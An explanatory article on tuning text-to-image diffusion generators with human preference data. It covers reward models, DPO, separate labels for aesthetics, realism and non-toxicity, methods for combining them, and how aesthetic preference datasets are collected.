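# Tuning Text-to-Image Generators on Human Preferences for Aesthetics, Realism and Non-Toxicity

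## How text-to-image generators learn from human judgements

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images (pre-training), then on a smaller and cleaner selection (supervised fine-tuning), and finally on judgements of which images are better (preference tuning). *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes this order as the standard pipeline for large models. Preference tuning shifts the generator towards images that people prefer, or that get high scores from a model trained to predict people's judgements. The judgements mostly concern how pleasing and how real an image looks, whether it contains anything harmful, and how well it matches the prompt.

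### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), calls them the dominant design.

Training starts from an image and its caption. A program adds random noise to the image, in an amount that varies from almost none to so much that nothing of the picture remains. Write x₀ for the image, ε for the noise and t for the position on that scale. The noisy version is then

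x_t = α_t x₀ + γ_t ε

where α_t shrinks towards 0 and γ_t grows as t rises. A neural network receives the noisy image, the value of t and the caption c, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers. It outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, c), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the noise that the program really added:

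‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of images to reduce the difference between the noise the network predicts and the noise the program added. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the program keeps a record of the added noise.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner picture goes back into the network with the prompt. The rough layout appears early and the detail late. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tracked this process over 40 steps by scoring the network's best guess at the finished picture along the way. Every guess scored low up to about step 15, and the scores generally separated good outcomes from bad ones only from about step 30. Different starting noise produces a different picture for the same prompt, so developers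 can easily generate several candidates for people to compare.

To save computation, many generators do all this on a compressed representation of the image and decode it into pixels at the end. Flow-matching models instead learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point should move on its way from noise to image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow-matching models are both based on a velocity field that carries noise to data, and tuning methods for one generally have a counterpart for the other.

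### Why imitating web images falls short

Lai and colleagues show that the estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of all the noise that could have led to the given noisy picture, based on the training set. A perfectly trained generator therefore reproduces the mix of images it was trained on. If one in ten training pictures captioned "portrait" is badly lit, about one in ten generated portraits will be too, unless the sampler steers the process in some other way. The loss doesn't measure whether people like the result, and it doesn't weigh errors as a viewer would. For example, a sixth finger adds little to the squared error because it covers a tiny part of the picture, though it may be the first thing a person notices.

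So the quality of the training images matters a great deal, and the unfiltered data is poor. *Mage-Flow* (2026) began with about 10 billion image-text pairs and kept about 1.3 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) discards images that score below 60 on an automatic measure of aesthetics or below 4.0 on a separate measure of technical quality. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) filters LAION, a large public collection of web images, and several other sources for resolution, aesthetic quality, clarity, colour saturation and safety. Such filters remove the worst images, but the generator still learns to imitate the mediocre ones that pass.

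Web captions also cause problems because they may be product titles, file names or jokes, which are unlike the prompts people give a generator. Developers now replace many of them with machine-written descriptions, which average about 200 tokens (pieces of words) in the LAION-based collection just mentioned. For LLaDA-Image's fine-tuning data, a second model also compares each caption with its picture and discards captions that mention objects, attributes or text not in the picture. *Lens* (2026), trained on about 800 million filtered images, uses detailed captions because they are closer to the prompts the model receives in use. Mage-Flow trains on captions of several lengths for a similar reason.

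This only partly closes the gap. Xu and colleagues found that many real prompts contain phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which users add to get a better picture rather than to describe an object. Someone writing an accurate caption for a holiday snapshot would have no reason to include them. Images from prompts with a larger share of these phrases generally received higher ratings.

The faults were easy to see in early models. Xu and colleagues had annotators inspect images made from 8,878 real prompts. The annotators marked body problems (distorted, missing or duplicated body parts) at an average rate of 21.14% and unwanted repetition at 3.16%. They also found some toxic, pornographic and violent images, mostly when the prompt suggested such content. The images came from an early generation of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, so these rates don't describe today's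 models.

Supervised fine-tuning partly solves this problem. *SeFi-Image* (2026) filters data for this stage much more strictly than for pre-training, with minimum scores for aesthetics, technical quality, composition, clarity of the subject and other qualities. But fine-tuning still only gives the generator good examples to copy, whereas comparisons show which of its own outputs are worse than others.

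### The four qualities

*Aesthetics* is how pleasing an image looks to the people judging it. If two pictures both correctly show a mountain lake at dawn, most judges might choose the one with balanced composition and warm light over a flat, grey one.

*Realism* is how well an image could pass for a real photograph or a physically possible scene. A photograph-like street scene is unrealistic if its shadows fall in two directions. Datasets define realism differently. Xu and colleagues had images rated for "fidelity", meaning that objects have the shape and features they should. A unicorn with two horns fails this test, but a cleanly drawn cartoon unicorn with one horn could score well, even though it could never pass for a photograph. Their top mark for fidelity also required a beautiful picture, so the rating mixes realism with aesthetics. The reward model in *Z-Image* (2025) instead grades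 how AI-made an image looks.

*Non-toxicity* is the absence of sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful content. If a prompt for a family at the beach returns a sexualised picture, the picture fails this criterion even if it is well lit and lifelike. Xu and colleagues call this "harmlessness" and count images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful, so the boundary depends partly on the viewer.

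*Prompt following*, which many papers call text-image alignment, is how faithfully an image shows what the prompt describes. In one example that Xu and colleagues gave their annotators, the prompt describes a little girl at a sewing machine, so a picture with many little girls is wrong even if it has no other faults.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two images for the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. Comparisons avoid a weakness of absolute marks, namely that one person's five out of seven may be another person's six. To turn many comparisons into a score, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assigns each image a number r and assumes that

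P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If image a scores 1.0 higher than image b, the probability that a judge prefers a is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives about 88%.

The predicted preference between two images depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 0.2 and 1.2 give the same predicted preference as 7.2 and 8.2, so comparisons within one prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an image is acceptable. This is a particular problem for non-toxicity, because one harmful image can still be preferred to another.

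A reward model is a neural network that learns to output r for an image and its prompt. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which falls as the preferred image's score rises above the other's. Lai and colleagues work out how strongly each pair pulls on the scores. If the network already puts the preferred image ahead by 1.0, the pull on the gap is 0.27; if the network has it behind by 1.0, the pull is 0.73. Judgements that contradict the current scores thus have the most influence.

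The same formula works when judges disagree. If seven judges in ten prefer image a, the gap that fits best is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap measures how often judges choose one image and reveals little about how strongly any of them feels. Disagreement is common. In a sample that Xu and colleagues checked, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs on average.

Annotators often rank more than two images. A ranking of k images without ties yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the four to nine images per prompt in ImageReward give between 6 and 36 pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

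This approach assumes that a single scale describes everyone's preferences. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula implies that a beats c 88% of the time. It cannot represent two groups of people with opposite tastes and can only average their preferences. Liu and colleagues list diverse and conflicting preferences among the field's open problems.

### From judgements to a tuned generator

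The first step is to decide which qualities annotators will judge, because their instructions depend on that choice. Xu and colleagues wrote a document with definitions and borderline cases, and tested candidates on it before hiring them.

Developers then generate several images per prompt and ask people to compare them. The images can come from any source, though Lai and colleagues note that pairs from models close to the one being tuned make the learned reward more reliable on the kind of images it will score. Developers increasingly automate part of this work. In Z-Image, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes candidate pairs and people check them.

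Developers can use the data in two ways. They can fit a reward model and tune the generator to raise its score, or they can tune the generator directly on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, using a reward model takes more computation and is harder to keep stable. DPO is simpler, but it depends heavily on the quality of the pairs and is less robust on images unlike those in the data. A reward model, however, can score new images as the generator changes. Some developers combine the two methods. Z-Image's training starts with DPO on the more objective qualities and also uses a reward model that grades instruction following, AI-made appearance and aesthetics.

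Tuned generators are usually tested on prompts that were not used in training. In one such test, Xu and colleagues compared their tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the original on 466 real prompts, and human judges preferred the tuned version 58.79% of the time. This is a clear but modest improvement, corresponding to a gap of about 0.36 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The procedure came from language models. In 2022 OpenAI used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2023 several groups applied the idea to images. Lee and colleagues weighted a generator's training examples by predicted human approval. Xu and colleagues released ImageReward, which they describe as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image preferences. Wallace and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to diffusion models.

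### The tuning objective

Most methods of preference tuning start from one objective, even where they only approximate it. Write π_θ(x|c) for the probability that the tuned generator produces image x from prompt c, and π_ref(x|c) for the same probability under the reference model, the generator as it was before tuning. The aim is to maximise

E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the tuned generator's images over many prompts. Training on this term alone would favour whatever images score highest.

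The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the tuned generator for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(x|c)/π_ref(x|c)) over the tuned generator's own images. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the tuned one produces images that the reference model would rarely produce. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited set of images. Far from those images, its scores are little better than guesses, and a generator can get high scores with bad pictures, which is known as reward hacking.

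For a fixed reward the best possible solution has a simple form, which Lai and colleagues give as

π*(x|c) = π_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two images that the reference model produces equally often, with rewards 1.0 apart. At β = 1 the tuned generator makes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.25 the ratio is about 55, and at β = 5 it is only 1.2. A small β thus concentrates the output on a few high-scoring images and costs variety, while a large β keeps the generator close to where it started and yields little gain.

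The formula also implies two limits on tuning. In theory, tuning can only change the probabilities of images that the reference model could already produce. It also makes low-reward images rarer without eliminating them. If a harmful image scores 5 points below a harmless one, then at β = 1 tuning cuts its odds relative to the harmless image by a factor of about 150, so some harmful images would still appear over millions of requests.

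In practice, tuning methods depart from the ideal solution. Calculating the probability of a finished image takes a lot of compute for a diffusion model, so they work with the individual denoising steps instead. Some also leave out the penalty.

DPO comes from turning the formula around. Solved for the reward, it gives

r(c, x) = β log(π(x|c)/π_ref(x|c)) + β log Z(c)

The last part depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two images' rewards. The resulting loss contains only the generator, the reference model and the preference pairs. Developers who use this method do not need to train a separate reward model, but they still have to choose β.

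## Why the three qualities are judged separately and how they are weighed together

A preference pair records which image an annotator preferred, but not why. If an annotator prefers one of two beach scenes, the reason may be warmer light, a more natural hand or the absence of a half-dressed bystander. The label is the same in all three cases, so tuning reinforces whatever the preferred images have in common. Some developers therefore collect separate judgements of aesthetics, realism and non-toxicity, usually with prompt following as a fourth. Separate labels give developers more control over the result, but they then have to decide how much each quality counts.

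### What an overall choice leaves out

In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much an overall choice between two images leaves out. Their dataset, MHP (Multi-dimensional Human Preference), contains 918,315 image pairs. For each pair, annotators judged aesthetics, prompt following, detail quality and the images as a whole. Detail quality covers textures, blur and distorted faces or hands, so it is the closest of the four to realism.

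The group then tested whether reward models trained on overall choices could predict the separate judgements. PickScore, trained on the choices of people using a web application, predicted the annotators' overall favourite in 69.5% of pairs but their choice on detail quality in only 56.7%, where chance is about 50%. ImageReward's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 58.3%. Neither model was trained on detail labels, so neither should be expected to match a model that was. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can learn people's overall choices while learning very little about malformed hands.

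The qualities also conflict. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tuned SDXL, an open generator, with DPO on pairs chosen by an aesthetics scorer alone. The tuned model's image scored higher than the original's 81.8% of the time on that scorer, but only 46.4% of the time on a separate scorer for prompt following. The images became prettier but followed prompts slightly less well. This loss is unsurprising because the aesthetics scorer never receives the prompt. *APEX* (2026) similarly reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only to render text correctly raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but lowered the aesthetics score from 5.39 to 5.32. Aesthetics and realism can conflict too, since smooth skin and golden light may make a portrait more attractive but less like a photograph.

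A third reason is that the qualities need different judges. Aesthetics is a matter of taste, so the judges should resemble the people who will use the generator. Realism calls for someone who inspects hands, shadows and reflections closely. Non-toxicity calls for written rules and for people who have agreed to look at disturbing pictures. Xu and colleagues let their annotators skip tasks involving gore or pornography, and had to settle whether nudity in painting and sculpture counts as sexual content, given that many viewers in China consider it inappropriate. (They allowed it where the prompt calls for art, but not for real people.)

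Automatic metrics are also better at judging some qualities than others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a widely used aesthetics predictor agreed with annotators on 82.9% of aesthetic judgements but only 60.3% of those on detail. CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text, agreed with them on 82.7% of judgements on prompt following and 61.7% of those on detail.

### Why non-toxicity works better as a limit

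Suppose a developer has two images for the same prompt, each scored from 0 to 1 on the three qualities.

| | Aesthetics | Realism | Non-toxicity | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Floor of 0.8 on non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | **0.77** | excluded |
| Image B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | **0.75** | 0.66 | allowed |

With equal weights, B wins. If the developer favors aesthetics with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.77 and wins. The images and their scores on each quality are the same, so the weights alone determine which image the generator learns to imitate.

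Weights also determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. Under the second set, a gain of 0.1 in aesthetics offsets a loss of 0.7 in non-toxicity. Such trade-offs are often reasonable between aesthetics and realism, because a viewer may happily accept a less lifelike picture that looks better. They make much less sense for harm, because better lighting does not reduce the harm to a real person whom a picture sexualises.

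Setting a minimum non-toxicity score prevents high aesthetics or realism scores from making up for harm. The developer first removes every image that scores below, say, 0.8 on non-toxicity and then compares the rest on the other two qualities. A minimum also makes sense because most generated images are already harmless and gain nothing from a higher non-toxicity score, whereas most could look better or more realistic.

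A floor of 0.8 rejects an image scored 0.79 and accepts one scored 0.81, although the scorer's error may be larger than that difference. If the floor is too high, it removes medical illustrations and classical nudes. A floor also needs absolute scores, and comparing images within a prompt gives only relative ones, so annotators have to mark each image as acceptable or not. If every image for a prompt falls below the floor, the developer has to drop the prompt or generate more images. The floor should therefore be set carefully, but a weighted sum has the same scorer errors, and they are harder to see in the total.

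### How multi-aspect datasets are built

Xu and colleagues combined separate ratings with an overall ranking in ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward. Annotators worked through each prompt in three stages:

1. They assigned the prompt to a category and ticked boxes if it was unclear, sexual, violent or defamatory, or if it contained personal information.
2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt following, fidelity and overall quality. Harm had no seven-point scale. Instead, they ticked boxes for sexual content, violence, defamation of protected groups and psychological discomfort.
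3. They ranked the images by dragging them into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected a ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings.

When the qualities conflicted, the instructions usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of prompt following, so a less toxic image should beat a more toxic one that matched the prompt better. A clearly better match to the prompt could still win if the image fell only slightly short on fidelity and harmlessness and showed nothing in a sensitive area. If two images were harmful in different ways, annotators were to rank lower the one more likely to harm users.

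Annotation took two months and produced 136,892 comparison pairs. ImageReward learned only from the rankings. The separate ratings shaped those rankings, but the model gives a single score, and a developer can't recover a separate score for each quality from it.

MHP labels each of its four dimensions separately. Zhang and colleagues collected prompts from several sources and used GPT-4, a language model, to write more for thinly covered subjects such as plants and food, which gave 66,389 prompts. Nine generators turned these into 607,541 images. Three annotators scored both images in every pair from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The researchers converted each annotator's scores into a win, a loss or a tie, then averaged the three annotators' verdicts. Inspectors checked 20% of the work and sent back labels that differed greatly from their own. MHP has no label for harm, so a developer who tunes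 on it needs another source of data for non-toxicity.

The same group trained a reward model, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), on these labels. It takes an image, a prompt and a list of words that represent the quality being scored. The list includes "light", "color" and "tone" for aesthetics, and "hands", "face" and "texture" for detail. The model calculates how closely each word of the prompt relates to the list, hides the prompt words below a threshold, and compares the image with the remaining words. This lets one network give the same image four different scores.

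MPS matched the annotators' judgements 83.9% of the time on aesthetics, 83.9% on prompt following, 85.2% on detail and 74.2% overall. Without the step that hides words, accuracy on detail dropped to 58.8%. The researchers also trained four separate models with the same design, one per dimension, and these did worse on every dimension (e.g. 76.8% on detail). Separate labels therefore don't require separate models, and a shared model seems to benefit from seeing all the labels.

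Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, replaced human annotators with GPT-4 Vision, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. For their dataset, VisionPrefer, the model scored four images per request, giving each a score from 1 to 5 and a short written reason. They used separate requests for prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. The dataset has about 1.2 million preference choices, all made by the model. On samples from two human-labelled datasets, GPT-4 Vision picked the same winner as people in roughly 70% of pairs. Human annotators agree with each other at a similar rate, but a machine's errors may be more systematic and so harder to average out.

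For training, Wu and colleagues averaged the four scores. To test what each type of label contributed, they left it out, trained a new reward model and used that model to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the aesthetics labels, the tuned generator's win rate in a human comparison of aesthetics fell from 56.0% to 53.8%. Leaving out the fidelity labels lowered the win rate on fidelity by 1.7 percentage points, and leaving out the prompt-following labels lowered the win rate on prompt following by 1.4 points. Differences this small could partly be due to chance.

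Leaving out the harmlessness labels made a bigger difference. The researchers generated 1,000 images from prompts chosen to be unsafe and ran an automatic detector for sexual or otherwise inappropriate content. The detector flagged 4.4% of the images when the generator was tuned with all four labels, and 20.2% when it was tuned without the harmlessness labels. The second figure is about the same as for generators tuned with PickScore (22.3%) or HPS v2 (21.1%), two reward models trained on people's overall choices. The generator is old and the detector makes mistakes, but the gap is large. This is likely because the other three labels overlap enough to substitute for one another, while none of them contains much information about harm.

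### The case against separate labels

The most obvious objection to judging the qualities separately is the cost of labelling. In MHP, three people each gave two images four marks, for a total of 24 marks per pair and about 22 million across the dataset. A single overall choice by one person would need one click per pair. Machine labelling is considerably cheaper. Wu and colleagues finished VisionPrefer in about 15 days with two GPT-4 Vision accounts running in parallel, but labels made this way reflect what the model rates as attractive or harmful.

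The labels also overlap. In MHP's instructions, "clarity" and "light contrast" belong to aesthetics, while "a blurry overall view" and "light and shadow" belong to detail quality. A blurred picture loses marks under both, so blur counts for more in the total than intended. The fidelity scales in VisionPrefer and ImageRewardDB also mix in beauty. A developer who adds up such scores may think aesthetics has a quarter of the weight when it has more.

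Even when the qualities are clearly defined, raters may not judge them separately. Psychologists call the influence of a good or bad overall impression on each separate judgement the halo effect. Xu and colleagues found that average ratings for prompt following, fidelity and overall quality rose and fell together across subject categories. The generator may have been better at some subjects, but the researchers also suspected that when an image is bad enough, its poor quality affects whether people think it shows the right object.

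GPT-4 Vision had similar trouble. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt was for a toy giraffe dancing in a ballet skirt. The model wrote, in explaining its fidelity score, that the skirt is not a ballet skirt and the giraffe is not dancing, but it explained the same image's harmlessness score by writing that the giraffe is wearing a ballet skirt and dancing, as the text describes. The two explanations contradict each other, and neither question was about the prompt.

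These objections are more serious for some qualities than for others. Aesthetics and realism overlap so much in current labelling schemes that a developer with little money could reasonably settle for one combined judgement, perhaps with a checklist for visible errors. Non-toxicity has the strongest case for a separate label, because leaving it out did by far the most damage in the VisionPrefer test and a few yes-or-no boxes per image cost little.

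### Weighted sums

Once a developer has separate scores, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here r₁ to r_K are the scores of an image on K qualities, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The developer scores all images for a prompt, calculates R for each and tunes the generator towards images with a high R. The method is common because nothing else in the training has to change.

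One weakness is that a score's influence on the total depends on how much it varies between images, as well as on its weight. Suppose that among images for one prompt the score for correct lettering runs from 0 to 1, while the aesthetics score runs only from 0.52 to 0.56. With equal weights, lettering can shift the total by 0.5 and aesthetics by just 0.02, so lettering determines nearly every comparison. *APEX* calls this variance hijacking.

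The other weakness arises inside the generator, because all the qualities depend on the same network weights. For each quality there is a direction, its gradient, in which changing those weights raises the score fastest. If g_k is the gradient for quality k, one small training step changes that quality by roughly

η (w_k |g_k|² + Σ w_j |g_k| |g_j| cos φ_kj)

where the sum runs over the other qualities j, η is the step size and φ_kj is the angle between two gradients. The first term is progress from the quality's own weight. The second is help or interference from the others. Take two qualities with weights of 0.5, gradients of length 1 and 3, and a cosine of −0.5. The first quality changes by η × (0.5 − 0.75), so it gets worse even though half the total weight is on it.

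*APEX* proposes a remedy for each problem. Before adding the scores, the method standardises each one across images made from the same prompt by subtracting their average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then recalculates the weights during training. A quality gets more weight if its gradient is large and it is still far from its best known value, and less if its gradient conflicts with the others. In the experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned on four scores: text accuracy, PickScore, aesthetics and DeQA, which measures distortions and other technical faults.

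| Tuned on | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| All four, equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| All four, adaptive weights | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

Equal weights brought most of the possible gain in text accuracy but little in aesthetics, as expected from the argument about variance. Adaptive weights gave up some text accuracy but improved the other three scores. However, the result for PickScore alone weakens the case for separate scores. Training on this single reward for overall preference produced the same aesthetics score as the adaptive method and a higher PickScore, and it slightly improved text accuracy. Only text accuracy and DeQA clearly benefited from the more complicated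 training. All figures come from single runs, and the same scorers were used for both training and evaluation.

Standardising would also distort the non-toxicity scores. In a group of harmless images with scores from 0.97 to 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation makes meaningless differences count as much as real differences in realism. This is another reason to apply a non-toxicity floor first and leave non-toxicity out of the sum.

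Finally, if one image looks better and the other is more realistic, a weighted sum reduces the comparison to one overall winner, and the loser's advantage disappears from the data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself (2025)* addresses this with a version of DPO that also uses a record of which image won on each quality, so pairs with mixed results remain useful. Reward models supply that record, so their accuracy limits what the method can achieve.

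### Selecting pairs on the Pareto frontier

A second approach chooses which images to learn from without using weights. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. Images A and B from the earlier example are both on it, because A scores higher on aesthetics and B scores higher on realism and non-toxicity.

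The frontier can include compromises that would not rank first under any weighted sum. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on aesthetics and realism. With any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the balanced image totals 0.45 and at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more, so the balanced image never ranks first. It is still on the frontier because neither of the others matches or beats it on both qualities.

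Lee and colleagues built this idea into calibrated preference optimisation, or CaPO. It needs no new human labels and works as follows:

1. The generator makes 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts.
2. Three reward models score every image: MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for prompt following and VILA for aesthetics.
3. For each reward model, a calculation turns the image's score into its expected win rate against the other 15 images.
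4. A sorting algorithm finds the upper frontier (images that nothing dominates) and the lower frontier (images that dominate nothing), and removes images that are on both.
5. Training draws one image from each frontier and teaches the generator to favour the upper one, by an amount that depends on the gap between their average win rates.

The win rate in step 3 is the average of σ(r_i − r_j) over all other images j, with σ as in the Bradley-Terry model. If three images have scores of 0, 1 and 3, their win rates are about 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. This puts the scores from all reward models on the same scale from 0 to 1. Unlike standardising, it also keeps small differences small, since a gap of 0.02 between two images' scores gives a win probability of 0.505.

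Frontier selection still relies on weights, because the average in step 5 weights every quality equally. It can also treat a bad image as a good example. Suppose the set also includes image C, which scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 for aesthetics, realism and non-toxicity, and image D, which scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. A dominates D and B dominates C, so A and B form the upper frontier and C and D the lower one. Training may then pair A with C and favour A, although A is more toxic. The effect would be weak, because their averages are 0.60 and 0.57, but it would be in the wrong direction. Here too, the developer should apply the floor first.

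The frontier becomes less selective as the number of qualities grows. If the scores were independent, about 3 of 16 images would be on the upper frontier with two qualities, between 6 and 7 with three, and between 9 and 10 with four. Real scores are correlated, so the numbers are probably lower in practice, but with enough qualities the frontier still excludes very few images.

### Merging separately tuned models

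The third approach tunes one copy of the generator for each quality and combines the copies afterwards. All copies start from the same reference model with weights θ_ref. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes that tuning made for aesthetics, realism and non-toxicity, the simplest merged model is

θ = θ_ref + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + λ₃Δ₃

where each λ sets the strength of one change. The changes may cover the full set of weights or only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones fixed. AlignGuard, a safety method, merges separate adapters for different kinds of harm.

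This method lets developers choose the balance after training. A developer might strengthen the realism change for a stock-photo service or weaken it for an illustration tool without retraining the model. A weighted sum or frontier selection requires a new training run for each new balance.

But a network's output depends on its weights in complicated ways, so adding half of one change to half of another may not give half of each benefit. With three changes at one third strength, each is also much weaker than in the model it came from. This is a serious drawback for non-toxicity, because the weakened safety change may let through images that the full change would have prevented. Lee and colleagues also object that each copy trains on a single reward, which makes it easier for the copy to exploit that reward's faults before merging begins.

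They compared all three approaches on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with equal weights throughout. For merging, they used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of model weights and worked slightly better than following a straight line. The table gives the average scores with the CaPO training loss.

| | SDXL: overall | SDXL: prompt following | SDXL: aesthetics | SD3: overall | SD3: prompt following | SD3: aesthetics |
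|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| Weighted sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 | **13.60** | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| Frontier selection | **11.66** | **0.839** | **6.340** | 13.58 | **0.914** | **5.943** |

Frontier selection came first in five of six columns, but its lead was often small compared with all three methods' gains over the original model. The weighted sum probably did so well because it used the same calibrated win rates, which avoided unequal scales. Merging was the least consistent method, with the best overall score on Stable Diffusion 3 but clearly the worst of the three on SDXL.

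The same three reward models guided the training and produced the scores, and people did not judge the images in this comparison. GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the image, provides some independent support. CaPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.68 to 0.71. None of the three rewards measured realism or non-toxicity separately, so the results give little evidence of how the methods would handle a conflict between beauty and safety.

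## Collecting aesthetic judgements and training a model to predict them

Every method of combining qualities starts from a score for each image, and for aesthetics that score comes from a model fitted to human judgements. The score's meaning depends on who the raters are, which prompts and images they see, how they compare the images, what question they answer and which of their answers count, which developers decide before training. The public datasets differ in all these choices, so two reward models that both predict "human preference" can rank the same images differently.

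### A score from the image alone

The simplest predictor scores each image on its own. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, wanted to find the attractive pictures among the billions of web images in LAION-5B, so he trained a model to predict the ratings people gave when asked "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" He trained the first version on 5,000 rated AI-generated images, and the second on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and about 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site.

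The model works on a summary of the image. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns the image x into a list of numbers e(x), called an embedding. The predictor then calculates

score = w · e(x) + b

so it multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Schuhmann also tried networks with more layers, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He kept the linear version because, in his subjective view, it gave the best-looking results when it sorted web images.

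Of the 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions, about 600 million scored 5 or higher and only 12 million scored 6 or higher. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the 600 million, so the predictor's biases affected the generator before any preference tuning. Such predictors are still in use. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of models for robots and other physical systems, uses one to score generated images, alongside a newer reward model that also takes the prompt as input.

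### Where the prompts and images come from

Reward models that use the prompt need several images per prompt. The easiest source is people who are already generating images. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the chat history of a Discord channel. Users there typed a prompt, a bot returned two to four Stable Diffusion images (nearly always four), and the user sent one back for refinement. The researchers counted that image as the preferred one. The resulting 25,205 choices by 2,659 people form the first version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD v1).

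Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application to collect users' preferences between generated images. A user writes a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The main advantage is that the judge wrote the prompt and knows what it was meant to produce, whereas a paid worker has to guess.

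But volunteers use some prompts much more often than others. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples come from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues compensate by giving examples from frequent prompts less weight in training. Users also add many style words to their prompts. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large public collection, name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a website for artists. Some prompts ask for contradictory styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism.

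For HPD v2, Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as one plain sentence. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the style of two named artists, and ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of her. The rewriting makes the judge's task easier, but it removes part of the request, so a reward model is trained on fewer of the style instructions that people actually write.

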